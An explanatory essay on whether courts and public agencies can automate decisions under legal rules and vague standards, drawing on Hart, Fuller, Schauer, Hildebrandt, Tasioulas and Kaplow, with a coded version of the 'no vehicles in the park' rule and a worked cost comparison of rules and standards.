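# Human Judgment and Automated Decisions in Courts and Public Administration

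## Rules, standards and the ways decisions are automated

Courts and public authorities apply general law to particular people, as when a judge sets bail, a welfare office refuses a benefit or a city fines a driver. Sometimes the law lists the facts that settle the outcome, and sometimes it uses words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "exceptional", and an official has to judge what they require in the case at hand. Software now does some of both kinds of work, making some decisions itself and advising the people who make others. Critics expect it to produce absurd outcomes, which are results that the words of a rule require but that plainly defeat the rule's purpose or that its makers would have rejected. Defenders reply that fixed rules and algorithms treat people more accurately and more equally than human discretion, which is a decision-maker's legal power to choose between outcomes in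 light of the case.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between a rule and a standard. A rule lists in advance the facts that decide the outcome, while a standard leaves its application to judgment in the particular case. Both can govern the same conduct. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a speed limit of 100 km/h with a law that requires drivers to drive safely. Montana has used both approaches. Its traffic code at one time required only that a driver's speed be "reasonable" and "prudent", but a court invalidated the provision in 1998, as *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) notes.

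Under a numerical limit, a driver can check the speedometer to see whether he is complying. Under the standard, he may learn only afterwards, from a court, what the law required of him. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, made that observation about the duty to take reasonable care in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Schauer puts Montana's wording among norms so vague that they may have no clear applications. Hart's chapter is more cautious and, on this point, more convincing. He argues that even a demand for a "fair rate" has plain cases at the extremes, although they seldom arise in practice. A program could establish as well as a judge that somebody doing 200 km/h past a school in fog is not driving prudently, but the cases between the extremes need judgment.

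### Open texture

A legislature cannot remove the need for judgment just by choosing exact words. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, explained why in 1945 with the example of a cat. Suppose an animal looks, feels and purrs like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. We could call it a cat with strange properties or a new species. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) uses this kind of case to define open texture. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann thought this was true of most empirical concepts, the ones people test against experience, including gold.

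Vague words such as "heap" and "pink" already have doubtful cases in everyday use, and a more accurate rule can remove the doubt. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for example, calling a man tall if he measures 1.835 m or more. Ambiguity is even easier to fix. "To sanction" can mean to approve or to penalise, and a drafter can specify which. Open texture cannot be fixed in these ways because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" worked well until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Asking which of them is the real mother does not help, because people had never needed the word to distinguish between these roles.

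Hart brought the term "open texture" into law and tied it to legislators' inability to foresee every combination of facts, but he used it loosely. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart was describing something other than Waismann's phenomenon, and points to a passage where Hart treats vagueness and open texture as the same thing. Schauer separates two situations that the term now covers. In the first, the language doesn't settle whether a word applies, as with the philosopher J. L. Austin's imagined goldfinch that met every known criterion and then exploded. In the second, the words clearly apply but the result is foolish. Hart thought that law always stays open to new exceptions in the second situation. Schauer disagrees, both in the 2008 article and in *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), arguing that a legal system can choose to accept the bad result to keep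 judges and police officers from rewriting rules.

The difference between the two situations matters when software applies the rule. When a word's open texture leaves it unclear whether the rule covers a case, the text gives the programmer no correct answer to encode, but the program will still return one. An absurd outcome, by contrast, may occur even though the program applied the text exactly as written.

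### "No vehicles in the park" as code

Hart's own example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. To turn it into code, someone has to say what a vehicle is. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), a set of course notes, imagines a mechanical judge who looks at past cases and finds that all of them concerned things normally used on land, with four wheels, capable of transporting a person. As a program:

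```
if used_on_land and wheels == 4 and can_carry_person:
    refuse entry
else:
    admit
```

| At the gate | Used on land | Four wheels | Can carry a person | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| Ambulance on call | yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| Wheelchair | yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| War memorial truck | yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| Motorcycle | yes | no | yes | admit |
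| Helicopter | no | no | yes | admit |

The truck example comes from *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the reply to Hart by Harvard law professor Lon Fuller. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park.

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. Judging a rule to be either requires knowing its purpose. Fuller mentions two possible purposes, quiet in the park and the safety of people strolling there. Under either one, the program is over-inclusive for the wheelchair and for the truck, which neither moves nor makes noise. It is under-inclusive for the helicopter and the motorcycle, which Hart lists among the clearest examples of a vehicle. The truck's case would change if the purpose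 were also to keep the park pleasant to look at, since some citizens in Fuller's story think the truck memorial is an eyesore.

The ambulance is a harder case because it is loud and fast, and the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe. The reason to admit it, that somebody may die, comes from outside the rule. Schauer distinguishes the purpose of a particular rule from wider considerations of justice or policy, and he suspects that Hart would have balked at a judge who set aside both a rule's words and its purpose. Even if a programmer managed to encode the purpose of the park rule, the program would still exclude the ambulance.

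Other conditions replace these errors with different ones. The Pomona College notes also consider "capable of being self-propelled" in place of carrying a person, which would let rickshaws into the park but keep out large battery-powered toy cars. It would allow a wheelchair that someone pushes but not one with a motor. The truck might be allowed in if its engine were removed, though Schauer observes that people still call a broken-down car a disabled vehicle. An exception for ambulances on call would not cover a private car carrying a bleeding man, and an exception for "emergencies" would add another general word that needs interpreting. Hart saw the same regress in the canons lawyers use to interpret statutes, because the canons are themselves general rules that need interpreting.

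Schauer prefers Fuller's example of a statute against sleeping in a railway station to the "vehicle" example, because the meaning of "sleep" is harder to dispute. At 3 a.m. an officer arrests a passenger waiting for a delayed train, who is upright and gently snoring. He also arrests a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. If the statute were enforced using a sensor that detected sleep without error, the passenger would be convicted and the other man cleared. A condition can therefore be perfectly measurable and still be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

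A programmer also cannot define "vehicle" once and reuse the definition for every statute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr* (1951), in which Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind his tractor. Parliament had banned vehicles without pneumatic tyres from roads. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought that a coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of that Act, which served among other things to protect road surfaces. That ruling does not settle whether a coop on wheels counts as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart mocked the ambition to give a term one meaning throughout a legal system as the jurists' "heaven of concepts", and a program that used a single test for "vehicle" under every statute would have much the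 same ambition built into it.

### Finding the words that need judgment

Anyone who wants to turn a statute into software should know beforehand which words will resist. Guitton and colleagues tested whether people agree on that. Twenty law students at Maastricht University worked in ten pairs on parts of four European texts, among them the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the European Convention on Human Rights, and wrote down every word they considered open-textured. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

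κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each flag a tenth of the words at random. They will agree on 82% of the words (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), nearly always because neither flagged the word. If two readers who flag words at that rate actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

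The average reported in the study's abstract, 0.70, comes from a second round, in which each student looked at the words that only their partner had flagged and could adopt them. When the students worked alone, the average was 0.24. Readers thus spot rather different words on their own but mostly accept each other's finds. Guitton and colleagues checked for careless adoption by comparing the reasons that students gave in the two rounds, and found much the same mix. That check is weak, because a student who simply defers to a partner can tick the same plausible reasons.

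The study also uses "open-texture" to cover vagueness, ambiguity, under-specification and contested concepts such as justice. That suits a practical search, but it leaves out Waismann's point that a word like "mother" can seem clear until an unusual case arises. Even so, about 66% of clauses contained at least one word from the students' final list, and about 60% contained one from a list drawn up by only four people. For the GDPR, the share ranged from 48%, counting only words that both partners had flagged independently, to about 75%, counting any word that anyone had flagged. The team had picked laws in which it expected many such words, so these shares would be too high for a text such as a table of customs duties. Some of the same researchers have since used language models to find these words, in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (2025).

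### Three ways to automate a decision

The park program uses the oldest technique, hand-written conditions. A person reads the law and turns it into tests on recorded facts, and the software applies the tests. A person who fails to foresee a relevant fact builds the error into the program while writing it. If nobody thought of memorials, the program has no field for them and processes the truck like any other.

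Developers build a statistical score by fitting a formula to records of past cases, rather than writing the conditions themselves. The formula links facts in those records, such as defendants' ages and the court dates they missed, to an outcome. The result is often a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. The score doesn't reflect an unusual fact if the data has no column for it, so a defendant who broke both legs last week gets the same score as an uninjured defendant with an identical record. If the column exists but few past cases had an entry in it, the estimate for a person who has one is based on little data.

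A language model, software trained on large amounts of text, can take the wording of the law and the case file as input and write out an answer. The broken legs and the pedestal are part of that input if someone has mentioned them in the file. It is uncertain how much weight such a fact will carry in the output, and whether a sensible judge would give it the same weight. Agencies can also combine the techniques, for example by having a language model extract facts from a file and pass them to hand-written conditions. The contestable step, such as deciding whether something is a "vehicle", then happens during extraction, where an official who checks only the conditions will miss it.

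### Predicting a fact and evaluating conduct

A risk score can predict how likely a defendant is to miss court. After judges have released a few hundred defendants, anyone can compare the scores with attendance. If the scores are accurate, about one in five defendants with a score of 20% will have failed to appear. This is a real test of the scores, but it is incomplete because defendants whom judges keep in jail have no chance to miss a court date.

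Deciding whether someone had a reasonable excuse for missing a hearing is an evaluation, and no later event will show that the decision was wrong. A colleague may disagree or an appeal court may reverse it, but those are further evaluations. Developers can train software on old rulings and count how often its answers match them, but this measures how well the software predicts judges. If judges have been too hard on people whose bus broke down, software that matches them perfectly will be too hard on those people as well. Krištofík (2024), in *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, recalls that an interviewer once asked John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and he answered, "Nothing." He may have been right, but we would still need a way to find out whether the computer's evaluation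 was correct.

Evaluation and prediction often mix. A man who fled and a man who was in intensive care may both be recorded as "failed to appear". The data used for prediction then already reflect someone's evaluation of the absence, or the lack of one.

### How much is left to a person

At one end of the range, a camera photographs a number plate and software issues the fine. This is an automated decision because it has legal or similar effect and no person weighs the case before it takes effect. An authority may add a review for drivers who object, which helps those who know they can. In another arrangement, software decides the routine cases and sends the rest to an official. The software then has to pick out the unusual cases, but a list of conditions can identify only those its author thought of, so the program at the park gate would not have referred the memorial truck to anyone.

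In other cases, a person makes the decision with the help of a decision-support tool, which is software that supplies a score or a recommendation. When an official departs from what the tool recommended or calculated, this is called an override. Some tools produce a complete draft that takes effect once the official signs it. Others offer only advice, such as a summary of the file or a list of similar cases, and the official begins from the evidence. Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop the output. The term covers both a judge who reads the whole file before looking at the score and a clerk who signs each draft after a few seconds.

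## The argument that standards need human judgment

The case for leaving standards to people is far older than software. Its defenders draw on Aristotle, on Hart and on long-running disputes about how judges should read statutes. Most of them would accept premises like these:

1. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they fail to foresee.
2. Officials who apply general words exactly as written will therefore sometimes reach an absurd outcome, or find that the words do not settle the matter.
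3. When that happens, whoever applies the law should correct or complete it in the light of its purpose.
4. Software cannot do this, because somebody has to fix its categories before the case arises.
5. Whatever the outcome, people have a claim to a decision by someone who can give reasons for it and answer for it.

The conclusion is that a person should apply the standard. The first four premises support it because, if they are true, software will get some cases wrong, but the fifth would support it even if software made no mistakes.

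### Unforeseen facts and unsettled aims

In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that laws must be general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. A lawmaker provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. His remedy is *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity. When the general rule would give the wrong result, the judge should decide the case as the lawmaker would have done had he been present and known the facts. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

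The British judge Philip Sales (2021), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, applies the point to software. A program is also a rule that somebody wrote in advance for future situations, and he thinks it is far harder to adjust at the time of use than a rule that a judge applies.

Aristotle's judge only extends a decision that the lawmaker has in effect already made. Hart doubted that there is always such a decision to extend. In *The Concept of Law* he gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle everything beforehand. The first is that they cannot foresee every combination of facts. If the world had a limited number of features, and people knew all the ways these could combine, lawmakers could specify an outcome for each combination and officials could apply the law mechanically. The second is that the lawmakers' aims are themselves unsettled. People who ban vehicles from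 a park have decided that cars should not disturb the peace there, but not whether peace matters more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, because the question never came up. When a child brings a toy car to the park, somebody has to decide which matters more, and that decision makes the aim of the ban more definite.

This difference matters for software. A program could at least try to predict what the lawmaker would have said, using debates, earlier statutes and past rulings. If Hart is right, those records sometimes contain no answer to predict, because nobody has yet weighed the interests now in conflict.

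Lawmakers may also leave an aim unsettled on purpose. Krištofík argues that they use indeterminate words to require a value judgment from whoever applies them. He therefore expects this limit on automation to remain even if programs get better at handling vague language. But he also says that some wording is vague because lawmakers needed to reach political agreement during drafting. Legislators who wrote "reasonable" because they could not agree on a number may have had no view about who or what should apply the word.

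The premise about foresight is hard to deny, but it matters more for some laws than for others. Whether a tax return is late depends on two dates, so few surprising combinations can arise, while a parent's fitness to care for a child can depend on almost anything. Neither Aristotle nor Hart estimates what share of cases general words settle easily.

### Absurd outcomes and the judges who correct them

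Lawyers have long illustrated the danger of literal reading with a law of medieval Bologna, which punished with the utmost severity anyone who drew blood in the streets. When a man collapsed in the street in a fit, a surgeon opened one of his veins to treat him, an act the law covered if read literally. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf discussed the case, and William Blackstone later repeated it for English readers, reporting that after long debate the law was found not to apply to the surgeon. Courts in several countries now recognise an absurdity doctrine, which lets a judge depart from a statute's clear words if following them would produce an absurd outcome.

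The United States Supreme Court made much bolder use of this idea in *Holy Trinity Church v. United States* (1892). An act of 1885 barred employers from bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A church in New York had hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and the government sued for the penalty. Justice David Brewer conceded that the contract fell within the letter of the act, but the Court ruled for the church. Brewer reasoned from the act's title and a committee report that Congress had been concerned with cheap manual labour. He added that nobody should attribute an anti-religious purpose to the legislature of a religious people.

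The surgeon's case supports the doctrine better than the rector's. It is hard to imagine a sensible lawmaker wanting to punish emergency treatment. In the rector's case, though, Congress had written exceptions into the act for professional actors, artists, lecturers and singers, but not for clergy. Those exceptions would have been largely unnecessary if "labor or service" meant only manual work. Congress may have left clergy out by mistake or on purpose. A judge who calls the result absurd has to rule out a deliberate omission, and Brewer's evidence is not quite enough to do that.

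The American legal scholar John Manning based a general objection on this kind of uncertainty in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003). Statutes often result from bargaining. If some legislators want a broad ban and others want none, the bill that passes may not fully serve either group's purpose. An outcome that looks senseless to a judge may be part of the compromise that got the bill passed. If the judge corrects the clear words, she may undo that compromise and replace it with a law that no legislature passed. Manning would instead have judges read the words in context, including settled background conventions such as the defences that apply to crimes in general. The surgeon might then go free because he acted out of necessity, without a judge overriding the text.

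Defenders of the doctrine can reply that legislators cannot have struck a bargain over a question nobody raised. Probably nobody in Bologna supported the law on condition that it punish surgeons, so convicting one would not protect a compromise. Legislators who know that courts will correct absurd outcomes can also write shorter laws, without an exception for every emergency. This reply works well in the surgeon's case but poorly in the rector's, because Congress had plainly thought about exceptions. Congress could also amend the act itself, and did so in 1891 by exempting ministers, although too late for cases already under way.

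Another worry is that judges will correct the law in different ways, so that similar people receive different outcomes. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise". In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas answers that departures from a rule are noisy only if judges fail to respond to good reasons for departing. In the surgeon's case, every judge has the same good reason to depart from the rule. This answer is fair in principle, but philosophy cannot settle whether actual judges notice such reasons reliably.

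The premise that officials should correct the law is thus weaker than the premise about foresight. Someone who agrees with Schauer that a legal system may accept bad results to restrain its officials can reject the premise about correction outright. Manning's position is less useful to a supporter of full automation, because somebody still has to recognize that the surgeon acted out of necessity.

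### Questions that code closes

A statute can leave a question open until a case arises, but a program that applies fixed conditions cannot. Suppose a law lets tenants appeal late if they have "good reason". An official can read a tenant's letter and then decide whether the reason is good. A programmer has to decide in advance what will count, and might accept only a hospital stay of at least three days or the death of a spouse, parent or child. The program would then reject late appeals from a tenant who spent two days in hospital and from one who was burying the grandmother who raised her. The programmer, not the legislature, chose the three-day minimum and left out grandparents. He was neither elected nor appointed to a court, and the tenants may never learn that there was a choice to make.

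Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that even a careful programmer cannot write a legal norm as code without interpreting it. Computers automate deduction of the form "if this, then that", which is impossible while the scope of a term is unclear, so somebody must first decide what the term covers. Ordinarily a legislature enacts a text, an agency applies it and an independent court has the last word on its meaning. Hildebrandt argues that writing the norm as code combines enactment, interpretation and application in a single step.

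A legislature could respond by approving the programmer's list or enacting the code itself. This would answer much of the complaint about authority, although Hildebrandt asks whether code that legislators and voters cannot read would count as democratic legislation. In her *Introductory Address* (2023), she also argues that the gap between a rule and its execution protects people, though many think of the rule of law as closing that gap. In her view, a legislature or agency that controls how its own rules apply is judge in its own case, so even a properly approved list would need an independent court free to say that two days in hospital can be a good reason.

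Agencies settled open questions long before they had computers. A paper manual might also have said "three days", and its author might have had no more authority than the programmer, but an official could ignore the manual when the grandmother's case came up. A court may still overturn a program's decision, so the specification argument is strongest where few people appeal, or where the online form has no box for what happened. Hildebrandt worries about citizens who have to describe their lives to an agency in terms they do not recognise. She also notes that trying to repair fixed rules by allowing appeals would bring back the vagueness that the code had removed, because the grounds of appeal would be words such as "unreasonableness" and "good faith".

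Hildebrandt says that code "freezes the future", because the meanings of words shift while a program keeps the meaning its author gave it. If a housing agency had encoded "family" in 1960 as a married couple and their children, the program would have kept applying that definition as other households became common. Courts can adapt an old text to new conditions without waiting for an amendment. Krištofík gives the example of the European Court of Human Rights, which treats its convention as a living instrument, to be interpreted as circumstances change. Sales borrows an illustration from Richard Susskind, a writer on technology and the courts, in which someone playing Patience with real cards can break a rule or try a variation, but someone playing the computer version cannot.

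Automation does not always freeze the law. An agency can rewrite a definition and apply it to everyone within a day, whereas a court has to wait for a suitable case and may take years to decide it. But automation does change who develops the law. Courts do so in public, after the losing side has argued its case, and give written reasons that others can challenge, while the people who maintain a program may do so in a software update that nobody outside the agency sees.

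Hildebrandt doubts that developers can escape fixed categories by letting software learn from earlier decisions, since nobody can train software on future data and developers have to assume that new cases will resemble old ones. An agency that uses a learned score must also specify what follows from it, for instance that payments stop above a certain value, and this brings back a fixed threshold. People also have to label the old cases. Hildebrandt expects students or paralegals to do much of the labeling, so part of the interpretation would pass to them.

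These points apply less well to language models, which can take the grandmother's death into account if the letter mentions it. The premise that software cannot respond to unforeseen facts is therefore sound for hand-written conditions and most risk scores, but needs testing for language models.

### Reasons one can answer for

Better software could in principle reduce wrong outcomes, so Tasioulas looks for losses that would remain even then. He argues on terms that favour his opponents, setting aside mercy and equity and defining the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal demands, such as that laws be clear, public and stable. One of these demands, which Fuller called congruence, is that officials follow the law as announced. Software ought to meet this demand well, since it cannot get tired or be bribed.

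Tasioulas also criticizes Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who proposes a legal version of the Turing test. If a panel of expert lawyers found a program's judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges, Volokh would in principle let the program decide cases, because he holds that only the result matters, not the process. Tasioulas replies that people often have reason to care how a decision is made. Someone looking for a life partner, for example, has reason to choose for herself even if she believes her parents would choose better. In law, he thinks the main value at stake is rational autonomy, the capacity to weigh reasons and act on one's conclusion. The rule of law respects this autonomy by letting people work out what the law requires and plan accordingly.

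Tasioulas finds an early version of his view in Plato's *Laws*. In it, a free doctor investigates the illness, explains it to the patient and prescribes nothing without the patient's consent. A slave doctor prescribes from trial and error, explains nothing and hurries on to the next patient. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to software trained on a large amount of data. Even if both doctors prescribed the same cure, only the free doctor's patient would understand why he was taking it.

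Tasioulas sets four requirements for an explanation of an automated decision. First, it must exist and not be kept as a trade secret. Second, an ordinary person must be able to understand it. Third, it must justify the decision in law, and fourth, that justification must actually have produced the decision. Image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures would fail the third requirement if it decided court cases in a similar way, however accurate it was. So would Lex Machina, a system that predicts the results of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A law firm's name could explain why a litigant lost, but it would not be a legal reason for the decision.

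*Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) describes a study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, whose software predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79%. The software based its predictions on groups of one to four words that appeared frequently in the texts of past cases. Such a word group may correlate with a violation of the convention, but it cannot justify finding one. A developer could add a second program that writes a persuasive legal opinion for each prediction, but Tasioulas regards such an opinion as a kind of fool's gold because the reasons in it played no part in the result.

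This objection largely doesn't apply to programs that use hand-written conditions. The program that refused the late appeal can print the condition the tenant failed to meet, which is the actual reason for the refusal. Tasioulas accepts that older, rule-based systems might meet the demand for explanation. The case against automation is therefore somewhat divided, because the specification argument is strongest against the software whose decisions are easiest to explain.

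One objection is that judges are opaque too, since they may decide by instinct and write the reasons afterwards. Tasioulas answers that human judges could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for. That will not satisfy a tenant refused in a standard paragraph by an official with two hundred other files. Tasioulas is more persuasive on what reasons do for the person who receives them. If the tenant reads that his stay in hospital was no excuse because he could have telephoned, he can reply that the ward had no telephone, which he couldn't do if he were given only a score of 0.38. But he could reply just as well to an accurate statement of grounds from a machine, so the duty to give reasons does not by itself require a human author.

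Answerability comes closer to requiring a human judge. A judge can commit herself to the law and to a particular decision, and defend that decision when the losing party or the public questions it. Tasioulas holds that software makes no commitments. He grants that people are responsible for designing, buying and installing it. But they are responsible for a system, and they answer to everyone it affects. No person has decided this tenant's case, so there is nobody he can ask to defend the decision as their own.

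Tasioulas supports the point with a report from the psychologist Mandeep Dhami. Offenders she has worked with would rather have a human judge than an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself prefers algorithmic sentencing. Tasioulas interprets the offenders' preference as a wish to be respected as rational agents. Some of them may have been hoping for leniency, which a person is more likely to show, and Dhami's report does not distinguish between the two motives.

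His third value is reciprocity. Officials and citizens guide themselves by the same law, and at a trial each side offers reasons that the judge has to consider. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson use reciprocity in a different sense in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A magistrate who sentences a drunk driver could one day be tried on the same charge. She knows what prison would do to a life like hers, and the driver knows that the same law applies to her. A program cannot go to prison or lose its home, however accurate it becomes.

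The argument that judges should be people who could find themselves in the position of those they judge works well for ordinary criminal law, which applies to everyone, but less well elsewhere. A judge who is a citizen of the country where she sits will never apply for asylum there, and a well-paid official may never need the benefit he refuses. If reversible roles were a condition of legitimate judgment, many human decisions would fail it too. Reversibility is more plausible as one consideration among several, with more weight where the state may imprison someone than where it issues a parking fine.

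### Routine cases and non-human judges

The arguments from Aristotle and Hart show that some decisions have to wait until the facts are known, but not that a person must make them. Sales worries about current systems, but he thinks machines may eventually apply equity and decide hard cases as well as today's judges do. He suspects that both tasks ultimately depend on recognising patterns.

Some legal scholars disagree, arguing that AI differs from judging in kind, so more data and computing power will not close the gap. In their view, a judge needs social understanding to establish the facts and legal skill to assess them, and her reasons must be part of how she decides. They add that where the law gives her discretion, she has to weigh the case afresh, while a program trained on old rulings can only reproduce choices that other judges made in other cases. Lucy similarly argues that using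 algorithms to decide hard cases in common-law appeal courts would replace adjudication, so supporters cannot call it an improvement to adjudication.

This claim is partly about definitions. If judging means what human judges now do, a program that reaches its answers differently is not judging, but a society could still decide to change what it asks of judges. The claim is also about ability, which a description of how software works cannot settle. A program that processes words statistically may still give the bereaved tenant the right answer more often than a hurried official would. Only comparing the program's decisions with the official's could show whether it does, and that comparison would not address Tasioulas's point about who is accountable for the decisions.

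The existence of unforeseen cases gives even less support to the claim that a person must decide every routine one. Krištofík treats indeterminate wording as the boundary for automation and regards areas of law without it as good candidates. Hildebrandt asks whether some norms might be algorithmic in themselves, so that automating them would make the law faster and more predictable for the people subject to it. Tasioulas says he has not made an all-things-considered case against AI judges, and he expects the answer to vary with the area of law and the resources available.

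Sales suggests that software might one day recognise hard cases and refer them to a person. This would save a great deal of labour, but a list of fixed conditions could not identify such cases reliably. He also wants people to be able to challenge individual decisions afterwards, so that somebody can correct legal errors and consider equity and mercy. The woman who buried her grandmother could then explain what the form had no room for, provided she knew she could challenge the decision and the official who read her letter had the power to change it.

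## The argument for fixed rules and algorithms

Supporters of fixed rules worry that an official who can accept a late appeal because of a funeral can also reject one because he dislikes the tenant's tone. They accept that rules sometimes give the wrong result, but they expect that officials who can correct the rules will cause more errors than they fix, and that those errors will be unpredictable.

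### Rules that are sometimes wrong

In *Formalism*, Schauer (1988) concedes most of what critics say about rules. He finds little intrinsic value in them and nothing especially just about them. A rule works by excluding facts that a sensitive decision-maker would otherwise consider, some of which would have led to a better decision. People admire Solomon for finding the right answer to the dispute over the baby, not for following a rule.

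A minimum driving age of sixteen shows why a rule has to be wrong in some cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, notes that the age limit stands in for the purpose of letting only responsible people drive. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly, and some forty-year-olds do not. If an examiner may license any fifteen-year-old who seems mature, the age limit is only a rule of thumb, and she is deciding who is mature. It becomes a rule when she treats it as a reason to refuse even a mature fifteen-year-old.

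This strictness benefits people by limiting what Schauer calls decisional jurisdiction, the range of questions that an official has authority to answer. He describes a 1986 Vermont case in which state senator Hunter filed his nominating petition at 5:03 p.m., three minutes after the legal deadline, and the county clerk refused it. Hunter went to court, claiming that the clerk's office had wrongly told him to come in person. Under a strict deadline, a clerk decides only whether the petition is late, and anybody can check her answer. If she could excuse lateness, she would also have to decide whether three minutes matter, whether the candidate is telling the truth about a telephone call and whether his rivals would have a complaint. Clerks have political opinions too, and voters may not want one to have that much power over the ballot.

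Lawyers who dislike strict rules often imagine themselves as the judge. Schauer points out that the legal system also includes police officers, zoning boards and justices of the peace without legal training, and that rules make little sense if one assumes ideal decision-makers. He also expects that officials who reconsider the limits of their own role will conclude, more often than not, that they should have more power. This is a good argument for limiting an official's discretion, but doing so transfers that discretion to whoever writes the rule. When an agency automates a vague law, that person may be a programmer.

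In Schauer's account, American judges treat a rule as a presumption and apply it unless they have a very strong reason not to. They therefore accept slightly wrong results but may reject outrageous ones, for instance under the absurdity doctrine. One objection is that a judge cannot know whether such a reason exists without examining everything the rule was meant to exclude. Schauer tentatively answers that she can take a quick look and follow the rule unless she sees a reason too obvious to miss. The legal scholar Margaret Radin objected that rules would then prevail only in trivial cases. Schauer was inclined to agree, but added that a case that is trivial to the judge may still matter to the parties. A program that applies fixed conditions cannot take this quick look, so an agency that relies on this version of the argument still needs somebody who can notice an outrageous result.

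### Predictability for lawyers and for everyone else

Supporters of rules often say that people can plan around them. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, answers that they confuse a lawyer's ability to predict outcomes with that of the people the rule governs. A lawyer who already knows the facts can easily predict how a clear rule applies, but the people it governs have to guess what will happen to them before the facts exist, and most of them never read the rule.

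One of his examples is *Devillers v. Auto Club Insurance Association*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2005. A statute barred people from recovering insurance benefits for losses incurred more than a year before they sued. The insurer had corresponded with Devillers for two years before it refused his claim, and he asked the court not to count that period toward the limit. The court followed the statute's clear wording and let him recover only the last year's losses. To protect himself fully, he would have had to sue while the insurer was still considering his claim. Software that calculated the period from the statute would have reached the same result instantly.

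The legislature could fix this with another rule that starts the year on the day the insurer refuses. Raban thinks such fixes fail in some fields. People who cheat consumers keep inventing new methods, so a list of forbidden practices would be out of date at once, and ideas such as coercion and good faith involve many factors that affect one another's weight. He argues less convincingly that courts usually read a contract correctly when they depart from its clear words. His evidence is that the judges explain in their opinions why their reading matched what the parties expected, but judges who had misread the parties would have written much the same thing. He also grants that insurers and other frequent litigants study the law before they act, which suggests that clear rules may mainly help them.

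In a footnote, Raban accepts that someone could presumably turn a vague standard into a test with many factors and weights, though with difficulty and some error. He says this test would be as far from a clear rule as the standard was. A risk score is such a test. Two defendants with identical records get identical scores, but neither could have worked out their score beforehand. An algorithm can therefore treat people consistently without helping them to plan.

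### The cost of deciding in advance

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, compares the two forms of law by what they cost. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, lawmakers usually spend more on creating a rule, because they have to work out its content in advance. A standard is cheaper to create but more expensive to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who later judges what they did. If R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s are the costs of applying them once, and n is the number of cases, then:

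```
cost of the rule     = R + r × n
cost of the standard = S + s × n
the rule is cheaper when n > (R − S) / (s − r)
```

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 1,000,000 to write and 10 per case, and a standard costs 100,000 to write and 500 per case. The rule becomes cheaper in total at about 1,837 cases. On these figures, a law that applies to millions of tax returns should be a rule, and a law for a situation that arises twice a year should be a standard.

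This leaves out unforeseen cases. If they make up a share p of all cases, and the rule causes a loss L in each, the average case under the rule costs r + pL. The comparison also has to include the losses from officials' mistakes in applying the standard. The table assumes a loss of 50,000 when the rule fails and 20,000 when an official misapplies the standard.

| Errors | Cost per case, rule | Cost per case, standard | Break-even point |
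|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 500 | about 1,837 cases |
| Rule fails in 0.5% of cases | 260 | 500 | 3,750 cases |
| Rule fails in 1% of cases | 510 | 500 | never |
| Rule fails in 1%, officials in 2% | 510 | 900 | about 2,308 cases |

A small change in p can change whether the rule is worthwhile. If the alternative is a perfect standard, the rule stops being worthwhile once it fails in 0.98% of cases. An agency doesn't know the share of cases it has failed to foresee, and can estimate it only from past surprises that somebody reported. It also has to value the loss from each failure, and an average doesn't show whether that loss is a small overpayment or a family's home.

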